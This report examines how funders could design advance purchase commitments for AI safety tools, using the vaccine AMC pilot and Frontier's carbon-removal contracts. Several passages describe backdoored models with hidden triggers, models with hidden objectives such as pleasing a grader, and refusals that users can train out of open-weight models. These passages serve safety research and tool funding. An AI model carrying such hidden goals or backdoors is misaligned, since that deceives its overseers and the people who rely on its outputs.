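# Designing an advance purchase commitment for AI safety tools

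## Advance purchase commitments and the tools they would buy

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, at stated terms, if the product meets a stated standard. Funders use these commitments when a product would do a lot of good but its future customers would pay too little to justify inventing it. The best-known example is a vaccine commitment. According to the Center for Global Development (CGD), five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccines that would suit low-income countries. Frontier, a buyers' group led by the payments company Stripe, later made a similar promise for carbon removal.

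AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or because a system does something its developers never intended. They can name tools they want but cannot buy, and no funder has publicly signed a commitment to purchase one. The case for signing one depends largely on whether the tools can be described precisely enough to put in a contract.

### Six ways to pay for the same tool

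Suppose a foundation wants a tool that detects backdoors in AI models. A model has a backdoor if someone has trained it to respond to a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, with behaviour it never shows otherwise. The detector would inspect the model's internal computations and report whether such a trigger exists. The foundation could pay for it in at least six ways (the sums are invented).

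| Arrangement | What the foundation does | If no detector ever works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Pays a university team $2 million to work on detection for two years | The foundation has spent $2 million |
| Prize | Offers $5 million to the first team whose detector passes a test | The foundation keeps its money; the teams lose what they spent |
| Ordinary procurement contract | Orders 20 licences for a detector already on the market | Does not arise, since the product exists |
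| Advance purchase commitment open to all, or advance market commitment (AMC) | Promises $100,000 per audit, for the first 200 audits, to any supplier whose detector passes | The foundation keeps its $20 million; the suppliers lose what they spent |
| Offtake agreement | Signs with one named company to buy 50 audits at $100,000 each, payable on delivery | The foundation pays nothing; the company loses what it spent |
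| Prepurchase | Pays a start-up $300,000 now for its first three audits | The foundation has probably lost $300,000 |

Prizes and purchase commitments both pay only for success, but after passing the test, a prize winner can collect the $5 million and stop maintaining the code. A supplier under the commitment earns money only as auditors use the detector, so it has a reason to keep the software working and make it cheap to run. Christopher Snyder, a Dartmouth economist who helped design the vaccine scheme, makes the same distinction in the Statecraft interview *How to Shape a Market*. He says the reward under a purchase commitment grows with the quantity that reaches users and goes to a practical product that many people will use.

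A prepurchase resembles a grant because the foundation pays whether or not the audits are ever delivered. The aim is usually to keep a young company running long enough to find out whether its method works.

Terminology varies between authors. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) uses "procurement contract" for any agreement to buy an innovative product from a specified supplier, which is close to an offtake agreement. Snyder, in a Dartmouth profile, lists "advance market commitment" and "advance purchase commitment" as separate tools. The broad sense of "advance purchase commitment", which covers both the open AMC and the offtake agreement with a named company, fits AI safety better for now because it leaves open whether a buyer should pick the supplier in advance.

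### Push, pull and technological distance

Economists sort these arrangements into push funding, which pays for research effort, and pull funding, which pays for a verified result. Grants are push; prizes, AMCs and offtake agreements are pull. AI safety money is mostly push. A typical example is UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grantees of a programme worth £27 million in total. (Alignment research asks how to build AI that follows human intent.)

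Pull funding suits a funder who knows what it wants but not who can make it. It also lets the funder pay later. Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* points out that this benefits a donor whose investments are growing fast, and that by the time it pays, advanced AI may help to judge the entries. But suppliers have to cover their costs in the meantime. Clancy and colleagues stress that suppliers borrow at higher rates than governments, so a long wait for payment makes pull funding expensive and can shut out the teams most likely to succeed. That worry seems especially apt for AI safety, where much of the work happens in universities and small non-profits. It is one reason to run grants or prepurchases alongside a commitment, and Snyder himself treats pull funding as a supplement to push funding.

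How well a promise to buy works also depends on technological distance, meaning how much research is still needed to make a working product. Clancy and colleagues illustrate this with a 2007 US law that required fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into what they sold, which guaranteed demand for both corn ethanol and cellulosic ethanol. Corn ethanol had a mature production process, and its producers met the required volumes through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed scientific advances, and its producers fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly cut the targets.

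Snyder gives a hypothetical in which a very successful commitment for malaria vaccines multiplies investment tenfold and raises the chance of a working vaccine from 10% to 20%. Four times out of five, the funder would still have nothing to buy, and the scheme would look like a failure. If a product is too close to being developed, though, the funder may pay for something that was coming anyway. The best targets are somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious that the AI safety tools people most want are among them.

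### Two candidate products

This report considers two products throughout: an interpretability tool that finds hidden objectives in a model during an audit, and the certified removal of hazardous knowledge from a model.

An interpretability tool uses a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. Training sets the billions of numbers in a modern AI model, and no programmer writes the rules they carry out, so reading the code tells an outsider very little. Testers mostly question a model and examine its answers, which can miss a hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model acquired in training and that ordinary tests do not reveal. A model might have learned to favour whatever pleases its grader, including wrong answers. An auditor with a good interpretability tool could look for signs of such a goal in the model's computations.

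Developers would use the tool before releasing a model, and outside auditors would use it to check the developers' claims. Governments also have an interest in it. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that interpretability would help agencies deploy advanced systems safely in high-stakes settings. These uses make the tool a plausible product, and the audit is a natural unit of sale.

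Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. A developer might want this because a person has demanded that it delete their private records, or because the model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The crude method is to train a new model without that material, which costs roughly as much as training the first one. Unlearning aims to achieve the same result for far less money. Certified unlearning adds a checkable guarantee of how close the result is to a model never trained on the data.

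The most eager customers would probably be developers who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. They cannot rely on training a model to refuse dangerous questions, because users can train the refusals away. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be a stronger protection if the removal lasted. Developers would naturally buy the product per treated model, so there would be fewer, larger sales than with audits. However, the guarantee in the product's name applies to identifiable data, such as one person's records, while hazardous knowledge is spread across textbooks, papers and web pages that nobody has listed.

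Two of the usual reasons CGD gives for why buyers underpay for innovation fit AI safety tools well. First, the benefits spill over to people who never buy the product. A developer who pays for a thorough audit protects the public more than itself. Second, when a product is easy to copy, competition from imitators removes the returns from developing it. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, applies this point to interpretability, noting that a company that publishes a breakthrough method cannot stop its rivals from adopting it. Neither argument proves that a purchase commitment is the right remedy. Large developers have their own reasons to understand their models, and a commitment that pays for work they would do anyway adds nothing.

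Clancy and colleagues set a harder test, based on whether a funder can state the problem, specify a solution whose success it can verify, and identify the most capable teams. An AMC is workable only if the funder can do the first two. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as an example of failing the second, since a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. Under their scheme, such a funder should use research contracts, joint ventures or actively managed research programmes if it can identify the best teams, and otherwise a prize for whichever team does best relative to the others.

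That objection is sound for "safe AI" as a whole but has less force against a narrower product. A funder cannot specify safety, but it might be able to specify a tool that finds at least a stated share of the objectives that testers have planted in a set of models, without exceeding a stated rate of false alarms. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has designed something similar as a research competition. Red teams face blue teams under blinded conditions, so the blue teams must use their interpretability tools to expose deceptive behaviour that they do not know about beforehand. However, a tool could meet the contract by finding planted objectives and still be inadequate for the buyer's purpose because it misses objectives that arise by accident.

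Delaney sorts the possibilities similarly. He is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment in enough detail for a prize, and most hopeful about hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips, because engineers can write down what they need. Interpretability falls in between. Some of its problems have easily checked answers. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had backdoored. But Delaney also expects the field to change direction fast enough to make a prize for one approach irrelevant within a year. He cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, a once-favoured technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate, readable features.

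### How far the idea has got

The general idea is a few years old. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, with interpretability as an example, but didn't work out any terms. The 2026 proposals mostly respond to the sudden prospect of philanthropic money. CGD estimates that the AI boom could lead to $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years.

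The most direct proposal is a brief one in an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. It suggests an AMC for "AI safety infrastructure", which it says includes interpretability tooling and outside auditing. If a vendor built a tool that met a specification, donors would top up the price for a first tranche of use by qualifying AI developers. The essay doesn't give a specification, price or test, or name a buyer. Delaney's suggestion is also only a sentence or so long, but it is more concrete about the product. The AMC would be for a set number of devices that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones.

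*Pulling on AI safety with money*, written for an essay contest on what the OpenAI Foundation should do, gives more thought to process. Its author had seen practically nothing on pull funding for AI safety and proposes first spending a few million dollars on an open contest for ideas, then a panel of experts to value each outcome, then lawyers and economists to draft the terms. A commenter raised what may be the most awkward objection to pull funding. Many technical alignment problems have no robust metric, so nobody could grade a solution, and where a robust metric does exist, AI systems may already be able to work on the problem without a prize. The author answered that AI systems do research best when a score shows their progress and worst when the goal is clear but the route is not, and that pull funding would target the second kind of problem. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves fairly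 few suitable targets, and there would be even fewer as AI systems got better at research.

Others have discussed related ideas. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* recommends that the foundation use advance market commitments (AMCs) for the products of AI-driven research in fields like the biosciences. Arbel's "market guarantees" would give priority in federal procurement to companies that lead on safety, which rewards the companies rather than buying a particular tool. A reader's comment on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a summary of the mechanism on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a group considering an AMC for AI safety "credits" but gives no details.

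Professional designers of pull funding have not taken up AI safety tools. A CGD post from August 2026 lists the Market Shaping Accelerator's seven candidates for pull funding, which total $10–12 billion. The accelerator has done most of the recent design work in the field. Its candidates range from about $12 million for sensors that check drinking water to several billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine, and include broad-spectrum antivirals, tests for infection in newborns, new uses for old drugs and a vaccine to cut methane from livestock. None concerns AI safety, although the post addresses donors whose money comes from AI. The omission doesn't mean much, because the list reflects what its designers know, which is mainly health, and CGD says it isn't exhaustive.

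The published record up to early October 2026 contains several short proposals but no full design, and no live commitment by a government, foundation or company to buy an AI safety tool that does not exist yet. The Schmidt Sciences competition comes closest in substance, but it supports researchers who will produce papers.

### What a designer has to settle

Going further would first require deciding exactly what the money buys. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is specific enough for a grant, with a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus, which could support a contract. Neither running case has a definition that specific yet, and any definition written today has to make sense for AI models that nobody has built.

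The commitment must also specify how delivery will be checked and by whom. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes a contest in which XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large prizes, changed the rules partway through. Several finalists then passed the objective rubric but failed a subjective judgement, and no grand prize was paid. Suppliers will not invest if they expect similar treatment.

The commitment must also set a price and a volume. The price should be high enough to attract developers without wasting money. Snyder argues that overpaying is the lesser error when a product is worth far more to society than it costs, because an extra dollar a dose does little harm compared with going without. Applying that argument requires an estimate of the product's social value, which vaccine economists can produce but AI safety researchers so far cannot.

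The fourth question is who makes the promise. Suppliers must believe that the buyer will still have the money in five years and will not force the price down once the suppliers have invested, a problem known as hold-up.

Finally, the design of the commitment depends on what the law already requires. If a law requires developers to have their models audited, auditors will need tools even without a foundation's subsidy, so the commitment can be smaller or aim at quality above the legal minimum. Without such a law, the promised purchases may be the only demand for the tools.

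## The economics of promising to buy, and the vaccine pilot that tested it

Suppose a detector of hidden objectives would cost a start-up $10 million to develop and would be worth $16 million to a foundation that wants to use it in audits. Building it would create a surplus of $6 million. But once the start-up has spent the $10 million, it can't get the money back, and the foundation can bargain as if the detector had cost nothing. If they split the $16 million evenly, the foundation pays $8 million. The start-up foresees that it would lose $2 million, so it doesn't build the detector.

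This is the hold-up problem. It doesn't require bad faith, since an even split looks fair to anyone who joins the negotiation after the start-up has built the tool. If the foundation gives up its freedom to haggle and commits in advance to pay 11, it gains 5 and the start-up makes 1, where otherwise both would have had nothing.

The example assumes that development always succeeds. If the start-up has an 80% chance of success, it needs a promise of 12.5 to break even on average. At 62.5% it needs 16, the detector's whole value. Below that, it would need more than the detector is worth, so a commitment to buy isn't worth making even though it solves hold-up.

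### Why a simple fund may change nothing

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presents the first formal model of an AMC, built around this problem. Kremer had proposed vaccine AMCs with Rachel Glennerster in 2004, and he, Levin and Snyder later advised on the design of the pneumococcal commitment.

In the model, a donor buys vaccines for a poor country from a single manufacturer. Before it can sell anything, the manufacturer pays R for research and K for each unit of yearly capacity, so a factory that makes Q doses a year costs KQ. It can't recover either sum. After that, each dose costs c to make. The donor can set up a fund F in advance, which adds a subsidy s to the price of each dose until the money runs out. The two sides bargain over quantity and price only after the manufacturer has invested. Both must agree to any sale, and the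 manufacturer gets a share β of the gains.

Leave research aside for now and suppose the vaccine already exists. If the donor values Q doses a year at V(Q), the manufacturer's profit without a fund is

β[V(Q) − cQ]/r − KQ

where r is the interest rate, and dividing by it converts a yearly income into a lump sum today. The manufacturer pays for the whole factory but keeps only a fraction β of what the factory earns, so it builds as though capacity cost 1/β times its true price. With an even split, it behaves as if factories cost twice as much as they do.

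A subsidy looks like the obvious cure. But Kremer and colleagues prove that it does nothing for capacity if it comes out of a fixed, interest-bearing fund and there is only one supplier. A manufacturer that sells Q doses a year draws sQ a year until some date T, when the fund is empty. The value today of those payments is sQ(1 − e^(−rT))/r. But T is the date by which the payments have used up the deposit and all the interest on it, so their value today always equals F, whatever Q is. Bargaining gives the manufacturer its usual share of this money, and its profit becomes

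β[V(Q) − cQ]/r − KQ + βF

The new term doesn't contain Q. It makes the manufacturer richer without giving it any reason to build a bigger factory.

The same thing would happen with audits. Take the AMC for backdoor detection from the table in the previous section, which sets aside $20 million and pays $100,000 an audit, and suppose the money earns 5% interest. A supplier that does 20 audits a year collects $2 million a year for nearly 14 years, or about $28 million. One that does 100 a year collects $10 million a year for just over two years, or about $21 million. In today's money, both streams are worth $20 million, so the subsidy gives the supplier no reason to hire the staff for 100. (Below 10 audits a year the equivalence breaks down, because the payments don't keep up with the interest and the fund never empties.)

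The proof assumes that the supplier discounts future income at the rate the fund earns. Many start-ups borrow at much higher rates. They would rather have the money sooner, so a simple fund would give them some reason to expand. The result is best read as a warning that a large fund can have a small effect.

A permanent subsidy would restore the incentive, because selling more today would not end it sooner, but few donors can promise to pay forever. Kremer and colleagues get the same effect with a supply commitment, which caps the share of the fund a supplier can collect at the share of a target volume it delivers. If the target is 100 audits a year, a supplier that delivers 20 can collect at most a fifth of the money. A forcing contract is stricter and pays the subsidy only if the supplier delivers the full target. The donor could also pay directly for capacity, but the supplier might then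 build a shabby factory, collect the money and abandon it.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the value to the donor of an extra unit of capacity starts at 20 a year and falls by 1 with each unit added. Each unit costs 2 a year to run and the equivalent of 4 a year to build, and the supplier keeps a quarter of the gains. A donor that owned the factory would build 14 units. The supplier builds 2 on its own, and a simple fund of any size doesn't change that. The best supply commitment raises the number to about 11, and a forcing contract raises it to 14. The supply commitment falls short because the donor pays the same rate for every unit and, like any dominant buyer, orders less to keep that rate down.

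### Locked money and the user's copayment

All of this assumes that the donor has locked the fund away. If the donor can redirect the money, Kremer and colleagues find that a simple fund creates no incentive. The donor could spend any money paid to the supplier on something else, so the fund adds nothing to what the two sides have to divide, and the supplier expects the same deal it would have got without a fund. The incentive also disappears if the interest goes back to the donor. It improves if the interest goes to an outsider, such as the bank that holds the account, because the donor and the supplier then both want to empty the fund quickly. How an escrow account and its trustee would work depends on who the buyer is.

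The model also gives a reason to let someone other than the donor negotiate. A supplier can raise its price by holding back capacity, but it gains less from this when the buyer is less eager for the product. An agent who values the product less than the donor does will therefore get more capacity built.

With a technologically distant product, the supplier must first decide whether to do the research at all. Even the simple fund helps with this yes-or-no decision, because it raises the payoff from doing the research. In the earlier example, the detector costs 10 and is worth 16. If the foundation commits a fund of 4 that pays out when it buys the detector, there is 20 to divide, so the start-up gets 10 and breaks even. The fund has to be twice the start-up's shortfall of 2 because the start-up keeps only half of it.

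But a distant product is hard to describe in a contract. Suppose the start-up could also make, at no cost, a sham detector that passes the contractual test but is useless in real audits. With a fund of 5, the real detector brings in 10.5 and costs 10, while the sham brings in half the fund, 2.5, and costs nothing, so the start-up makes the sham. A bigger fund doesn't help, since it raises both payoffs equally. And the foundation can't credibly threaten to refuse the sham, because it has no other way to get at the locked money and would rather split it with the start-up than leave it there.

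To solve this, Kremer and colleagues propose a copayment, a small part of the price that the user must pay. They call it a "kill switch". A country that gets no benefit from a vaccine won't pay even a few cents for it, and without a sale the fund pays nothing. In the example, the sham now earns nothing and the real detector earns 0.5.

A copayment screens out bad products only when the user wants a good one, and it is less clear who should make the copayment for an AI safety tool. A developer that pays part of the cost of an audit has some reason to reject a useless tool, but it may also like a tool that never finds anything wrong with its models. An outside auditor would be a better choice if its reputation suffers when it misses a hidden objective. A developer that publishes its model's parameters might refuse to pay even a small sum for an unlearning method that works, because it bears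 little of the harm that dangerous knowledge could do.

### The pneumococcal pilot

The same three economists, who had a hand in the design, wrote the main account of what happened when donors tried this. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the donors pledged their $1.5 billion in 2007, when pneumococcus, the bacterium that the vaccines protect against, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. One vaccine already protected against the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines that covered the strains in poor countries were in late clinical trials. The target was therefore technologically close, and the donors mostly needed factories.

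The scheme started in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that helps lower-income countries buy vaccines. Its designers had begun with the simple fund and switched to a supply commitment on the advice of the economists. Suppliers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A company that committed to supply a given share of the projected need of 200 million doses a year secured the same share of the fund. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

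The fund paid this out as a top-up of $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so a company earned $7 a dose at first. The company then had to keep supplying the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose, the tail price. Averaged over the whole contract, the top-up came to about 75 cents a dose. The countries that used the vaccine made a copayment that started at 20 cents a dose.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and the yearly supply was enough for more than 50 million children. The economists estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives in a decade, and that at the initial prices it cost $83 to save a year of healthy life. In 2019, according to Gavi, coverage in the countries it supports reached 49%, slightly above the worldwide average of 48%.

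These figures show that the vaccine was a good buy, but not that the commitment was. Kremer and colleagues concede that "we lack a valid counterfactual". Nobody knows whether the vaccines would have arrived anyway, at what price, or how much push funding donors would have spent instead. The best available comparison is with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in children, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

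Three reviewers assessed these claims for The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of research. Their reviews, collected in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, 2023), were favourable overall. Dan Tortorice asked for more empirical work with other counterfactuals. Joel Tan compared the vaccine with three others and judged the result fairly robust. But he suspected that it overstated the benefit, because it relied on an old estimate of the disease burden, and deaths and illness from pneumococcus had been falling in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. The economists replied that they might equally have understated the benefit, since they had not counted any gain from faster vaccine development.

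The spreadsheet *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* compares the pneumococcal vaccine with a wider set of vaccines. Average coverage in Gavi countries was 49% over the 12 years from the pneumococcal vaccine's introduction. Over comparable 12-year periods it was 12% for rotavirus vaccine, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The comparisons are imperfect because HPV vaccine goes to older children and the yellow fever figure rests on uncertain extrapolation. A more serious problem is that they all credit the AMC with the whole gap, although governments may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more because pneumococcus is the leading cause of severe pneumonia worldwide.

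The independent evaluators who reviewed the pilot after it ended in 2020 had the same doubt. According to Gavi's summary, they found that the AMC sped up the vaccine's uptake, but that demand might plausibly have been high without it. They credited the scheme with raising supply, especially up to 2015 or 2016, by making manufacturers more confident that someone would buy. They also found that it encouraged multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose. But they found no evidence that it accelerated research on new vaccines, which weakens the economists' reply to Tan.

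### The dispute over price

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors overpaid. MSF calculates in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until December 2019. The Serum Institute of India, the first supplier from a developing country, received 5%. Pfizer and GSK cut their prices by only about 15% over the decade. MSF complains that the designers set the $3.50 ceiling without the companies' cost data or enough people who knew the industry.

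Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that the expert group paid for interviews and consultants and still couldn't narrow the range of plausible production costs. But they think the relevant figure was the lowest price at which a company would take part, not its production cost. That price could be well above cost if, for example, the company feared that richer countries would demand the same discount.

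Kremer and colleagues also quantify Snyder's point that overpaying is the lesser error. They calculate that a price of $2 would have been better than $3.50 only if it carried less than a 1.5% risk of driving the companies away. This assumes the donors' next-best option was to buy years of healthy life at $1,638 each, the average income per head in the eligible countries. The result is very sensitive to that assumption. If the donors could have bought a healthy year elsewhere for $150, the lower price would have been worth a risk of up to 25%. They also accept that at least one company would probably have settled for less, since both stayed in the scheme when the price fell to $2.90.

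MSF's remedy, compulsory disclosure of costs, would have reduced the guesswork without revealing the lowest price a company would accept. The model suggests that a donor may get a better bargain by committing early, while neither side knows what production will cost, because the company can't yet exploit private knowledge of its costs. Kremer and colleagues show that this saving can outweigh the extra cost of paying for research. A commitment to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet would normally be made at this early stage.

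Price competition arrived late because a new supplier entered later than the designers had expected. MSF reports that shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and it blames early forecasts that were too low. The evaluators, looking at the whole period, thought the forecasts tended to be too optimistic and had reduced manufacturers' confidence in Gavi. Both may be right about different years. A supply commitment ties a company's effort to a forecast and gives the company little reason to do more when the forecast is wrong.

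### When the product is software

The pilot's clearest achievement was to get suppliers to build factories for a vaccine that already worked. For an AI safety tool, the research is the hard part, and copying the finished software costs almost nothing. In the model, as the cost of capacity approaches zero, hold-up of capacity disappears and a simple AMC for an existing product no longer improves the outcome. The theory still supports a commitment that pays for research, but the pilot offers little evidence about whether one would work. MSF points out that a vaccine of the type the AMC paid for had been on the market since 2000, and that poor countries lacked it because of its price.

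Software does have something like capacity, though. Someone has to adapt an interpretability tool to each new model, run it on expensive computers and interpret the results, and a few specialists can do only so many audits a year. Model turnover, the replacement of AI models by newer ones on which a tool may no longer work, makes this cost recur. A supplier that stops adapting its tool after selling one successful version is like a vaccine maker that closes its factory. The commitment could therefore measure supply by how many models a supplier covers and how quickly it updates its tool. If the buyer names ten model families that auditors need to examine, a supplier that agrees to cover three of them, and to update its tool within a set number of weeks of each release, might reserve up to 30% of the fund, just as suppliers in the pilot reserved shares based on the doses they committed to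 supply.

For unlearning, the scarce inputs would be the computing and staff time needed to treat and test each model. Because there would be only a few large sales, a forcing contract might be simpler, with the fund paying only if the supplier treats every model on an agreed list. That would be a heavy risk for a small company, particularly if developers can deny it access to their models. A vaccine maker can build a factory without its customer's permission, but an outside supplier needs access to a private model's internals to adapt a tool to it. The contract would have to excuse a supplier whom a developer turns away, or it would recreate the hold-up problem with the developer in the buyer's place.

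### Would a commitment add anything?

The case for promising to buy AI safety tools has four premises: companies and researchers invest too little in the tools, they underinvest because they doubt that anyone will pay, a buyer can specify the product, and suppliers will believe the promise. The economics above mostly concerns what happens when all four premises are true.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already work on some of these tools, and all three have published interpretability research by their own staff. When a developer makes a tool for itself, hold-up can't arise, because the maker and the user are the same company. In the model, a donor that owns the factory builds as much capacity as its own valuation of the product justifies, but a developer's valuation leaves out most of the benefit to the public. In-house work is therefore evidence against a general claim of underinvestment,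 but weaker evidence against a narrower claim about tools that mainly help outsiders. One example is a detector that an independent auditor can run on several companies' models. No developer has much reason to build it for its rivals, or to make it especially good at exposing the developer's own mistakes.

Venture capitalists have also backed companies that sell interpretability, such as Goodfire, which suggests that uncertain demand doesn't deter every investor. The effect of a commitment would depend on what demand these investors expect. If they are betting that businesses will pay to debug and customise their models, they are financing a related product, and a commitment could steer an existing company towards audits for much less than it would cost to create one. If they already expect auditors and regulators to become big customers, the commitment would pay for tools that were already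 on their way. Pfizer and GSK were in much the same position, with vaccines in late trials before the AMC started.

Tools that also speed up the development of more capable AI are the hardest to judge. A developer that can see why its model fails can usually improve it, so some interpretability work pays for itself. Unlearning also has commercial uses, such as removing personal data. Subsidising the whole tool would then waste money, and it might also accelerate capabilities, which some safety funders would consider a harm. The commitment would have to pay only for properties that the market doesn't reward, such as a low rate of missed hidden objectives, or unlearning that holds up when an attacker tries to restore the removed knowledge, and this makes the product harder to specify.

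Hold-up discourages a supplier whose customers want the product but will haggle over the price later. This seems to describe independent auditing tools, which several buyers want but none has promised to pay for. It fits hazardous-knowledge removal less well, because the developers who would have to use it may not want it at any price that covers its cost. A commitment can still work there, but the funder would have to pay for nearly all of it, indefinitely or until a law created demand. The pilot's tail price, by contrast, depended on poor countries continuing to buy, with Gavi's help, after the top-up ended.

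Other constraints could matter more than weak demand. David Manheim, another of the Unjournal reviewers, thought AMCs were of limited use for new diseases and distant technologies, and noted that the bottlenecks for COVID-19 vaccines were testing, approval and manufacturing. The equivalents for interpretability might be experienced researchers and access to advanced models. If the same few hundred people would build the tools with or without a commitment, it would mainly raise their salaries. A commitment would do more if it drew people from neighbouring fields, as a larger market normally should over several years. Nobody has tested how much this would happen in AI safety. A funder could learn more beforehand by asking possible suppliers which projects they had shelved and why.

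A funder could also plan a comparison in advance, which the pilot lacked. Kremer and colleagues had to pick rotavirus as a comparison after the event. A funder considering two similar tools could commit to buy one and only monitor the other, choosing at random if it had no strong preference. An experiment with two products is tiny, but it would still give better evidence than a comparison chosen after the results are in. The funder shouldn't let suppliers choose the product. As Kremer and colleagues warn, companies with nearly finished products have the strongest incentive to lobby for a scheme and shape the specification in their own favour, and a commitment is least likely to change how much those companies invest.

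Whether a buyer can specify these tools depends partly on whether it can write a test that stays meaningful when the models change. Suppliers also have to believe the buyer's promise. The pilot's suppliers had ten-year contracts and donors that included five governments, but a start-up building a detector might have only a foundation's promise to rely on for as long as the research takes.

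## Frontier's carbon-removal contracts and their measurement problems

Frontier has bought carbon removal since 2022. It is a closer model for a buyer of AI safety tools than the vaccine pilot because it is a group of private buyers dealing with start-ups whose methods might fail. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide (CO₂) out of the air, store it, and charge by the metric ton. Frontier publishes its contract, its reasons for most of the clauses, and a running count of deliveries, so outsiders can follow its progress.

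### How Frontier buys

Frontier first pledged to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Its *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced a second round in June 2026, which Frontier says brings the total to $1.8 billion. Most of the new money will go to 10 to 15 projects, under eight- to ten-year contracts that can run until 2040.

Frontier now requires every deal in its second round to have a foreseeable source of long-term demand, such as a mandatory carbon market, an industrial regulation or government procurement. It wants a credible account of how public policy will cover the cost of a project's carbon removal by the time the contract expires. Removing carbon at a useful scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Frontier doesn't expect companies to pay that voluntarily. The vaccine pilot had Gavi and the countries it supports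 as later payers from the start.

Although Frontier calls itself an AMC, it works more like a series of offtake agreements, because its staff choose the suppliers. *Apply*, Frontier's guide for applicants, warns that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a purchase. Each buyer decides how much to spend each year. Frontier adds up these sums, vets the suppliers and arranges contracts on the buyers' behalf, without knowing in advance how many tons the money will buy. A start-up therefore has no claim on the pledged money until a buyer signs a contract with it.

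Early-stage suppliers can get a prepurchase of $250,000 to $1.5 million, paid up front. They need laboratory evidence that their method works and should be able to deliver their first tons within a year or two. Frontier's *Request for offtake proposals* (2023) describes prepurchases as a way to "pressure-test" new methods. More mature suppliers can get an offtake of $10 million to $50 million, paid on delivery, if they have tested their technology in a small real-world pilot and can deliver at least 10,000 tons within five years. Most of the money goes to offtakes. In 2025, buyers contracted $264 million of removal through seven offtakes and seven prepurchases, and the offtakes accounted for $254 million of it, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026).

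Frontier's *Annual update 2024* reports that Frontier had found the first customer for 26 of 33 prepurchase companies, and that its buyers were the first to sign in 9 of 11 offtakes. This is some evidence that the purchases speed up carbon removal, but, as with the vaccine pilot, nobody knows who would have bought a year or two later without Frontier.

### The contract, clause by clause

According to *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* (Bebbington, 2024), the contract has to suit the companies buying the carbon removal, the start-up doing it, and the financiers who pay for the start-up's first plant. Hannah Bebbington, who now leads Frontier, adds that rewriting the contract in simpler language cut negotiations from six months to two. The current version is Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025).

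Suppose a start-up plans a plant that will remove 100,000 tons a year, and a buyer agrees to take 40,000 of them each year at $300 a ton. The buyer then knows it will spend at most $12 million a year on tons, and a lender knows what the plant will earn from this customer if it works. Fixing the price before construction also prevents the buyer from demanding a lower one once the plant is built. However, if the start-up sells tons for the same year to someone else for less, the first buyer gets the lower price too, unless the other buyer has committed to a materially larger volume.

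The buyer pays only on delivery, which requires the start-up to certify the tons and a credit issuer to then issue credits for them. The issuer is a third party that has the tons checked against a written measurement protocol and lists them on a public registry. This protects the buyer from paying for unverified carbon removal, but the start-up has to finance itself until the credits are issued. The buyer reimburses verification costs up to a yearly cap, however few tons are delivered, so a start-up with a poor first year can still recover those costs.

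A project description sets out the technology and anything else the buyer cares about, such as the energy source or the kind of plant waste the project uses. The buyer can refuse tons that don't match, because a small change in the raw material can alter a project's net carbon removal. The description also protects the start-up, because the buyer can't later reject its tons for a reason nobody mentioned at signing.

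Before any delivery, the start-up must satisfy conditions precedent. The buyer must approve its protocol and credit issuer, and an independent expert must confirm that its yearly forecasts are feasible. Some deals add technical milestones. Arbor, a Californian company that turns waste wood into electricity and captures the CO₂, signed a $41 million contract for 116,000 tons in 2025. Latitude Media reported that Arbor must meet milestones for carbon removal and whole-system reliability before deliveries start in 2028. These conditions let the buyer sign early without approving a project it hasn't seen in full, and financiers usually release their money only after the start-up has met them.

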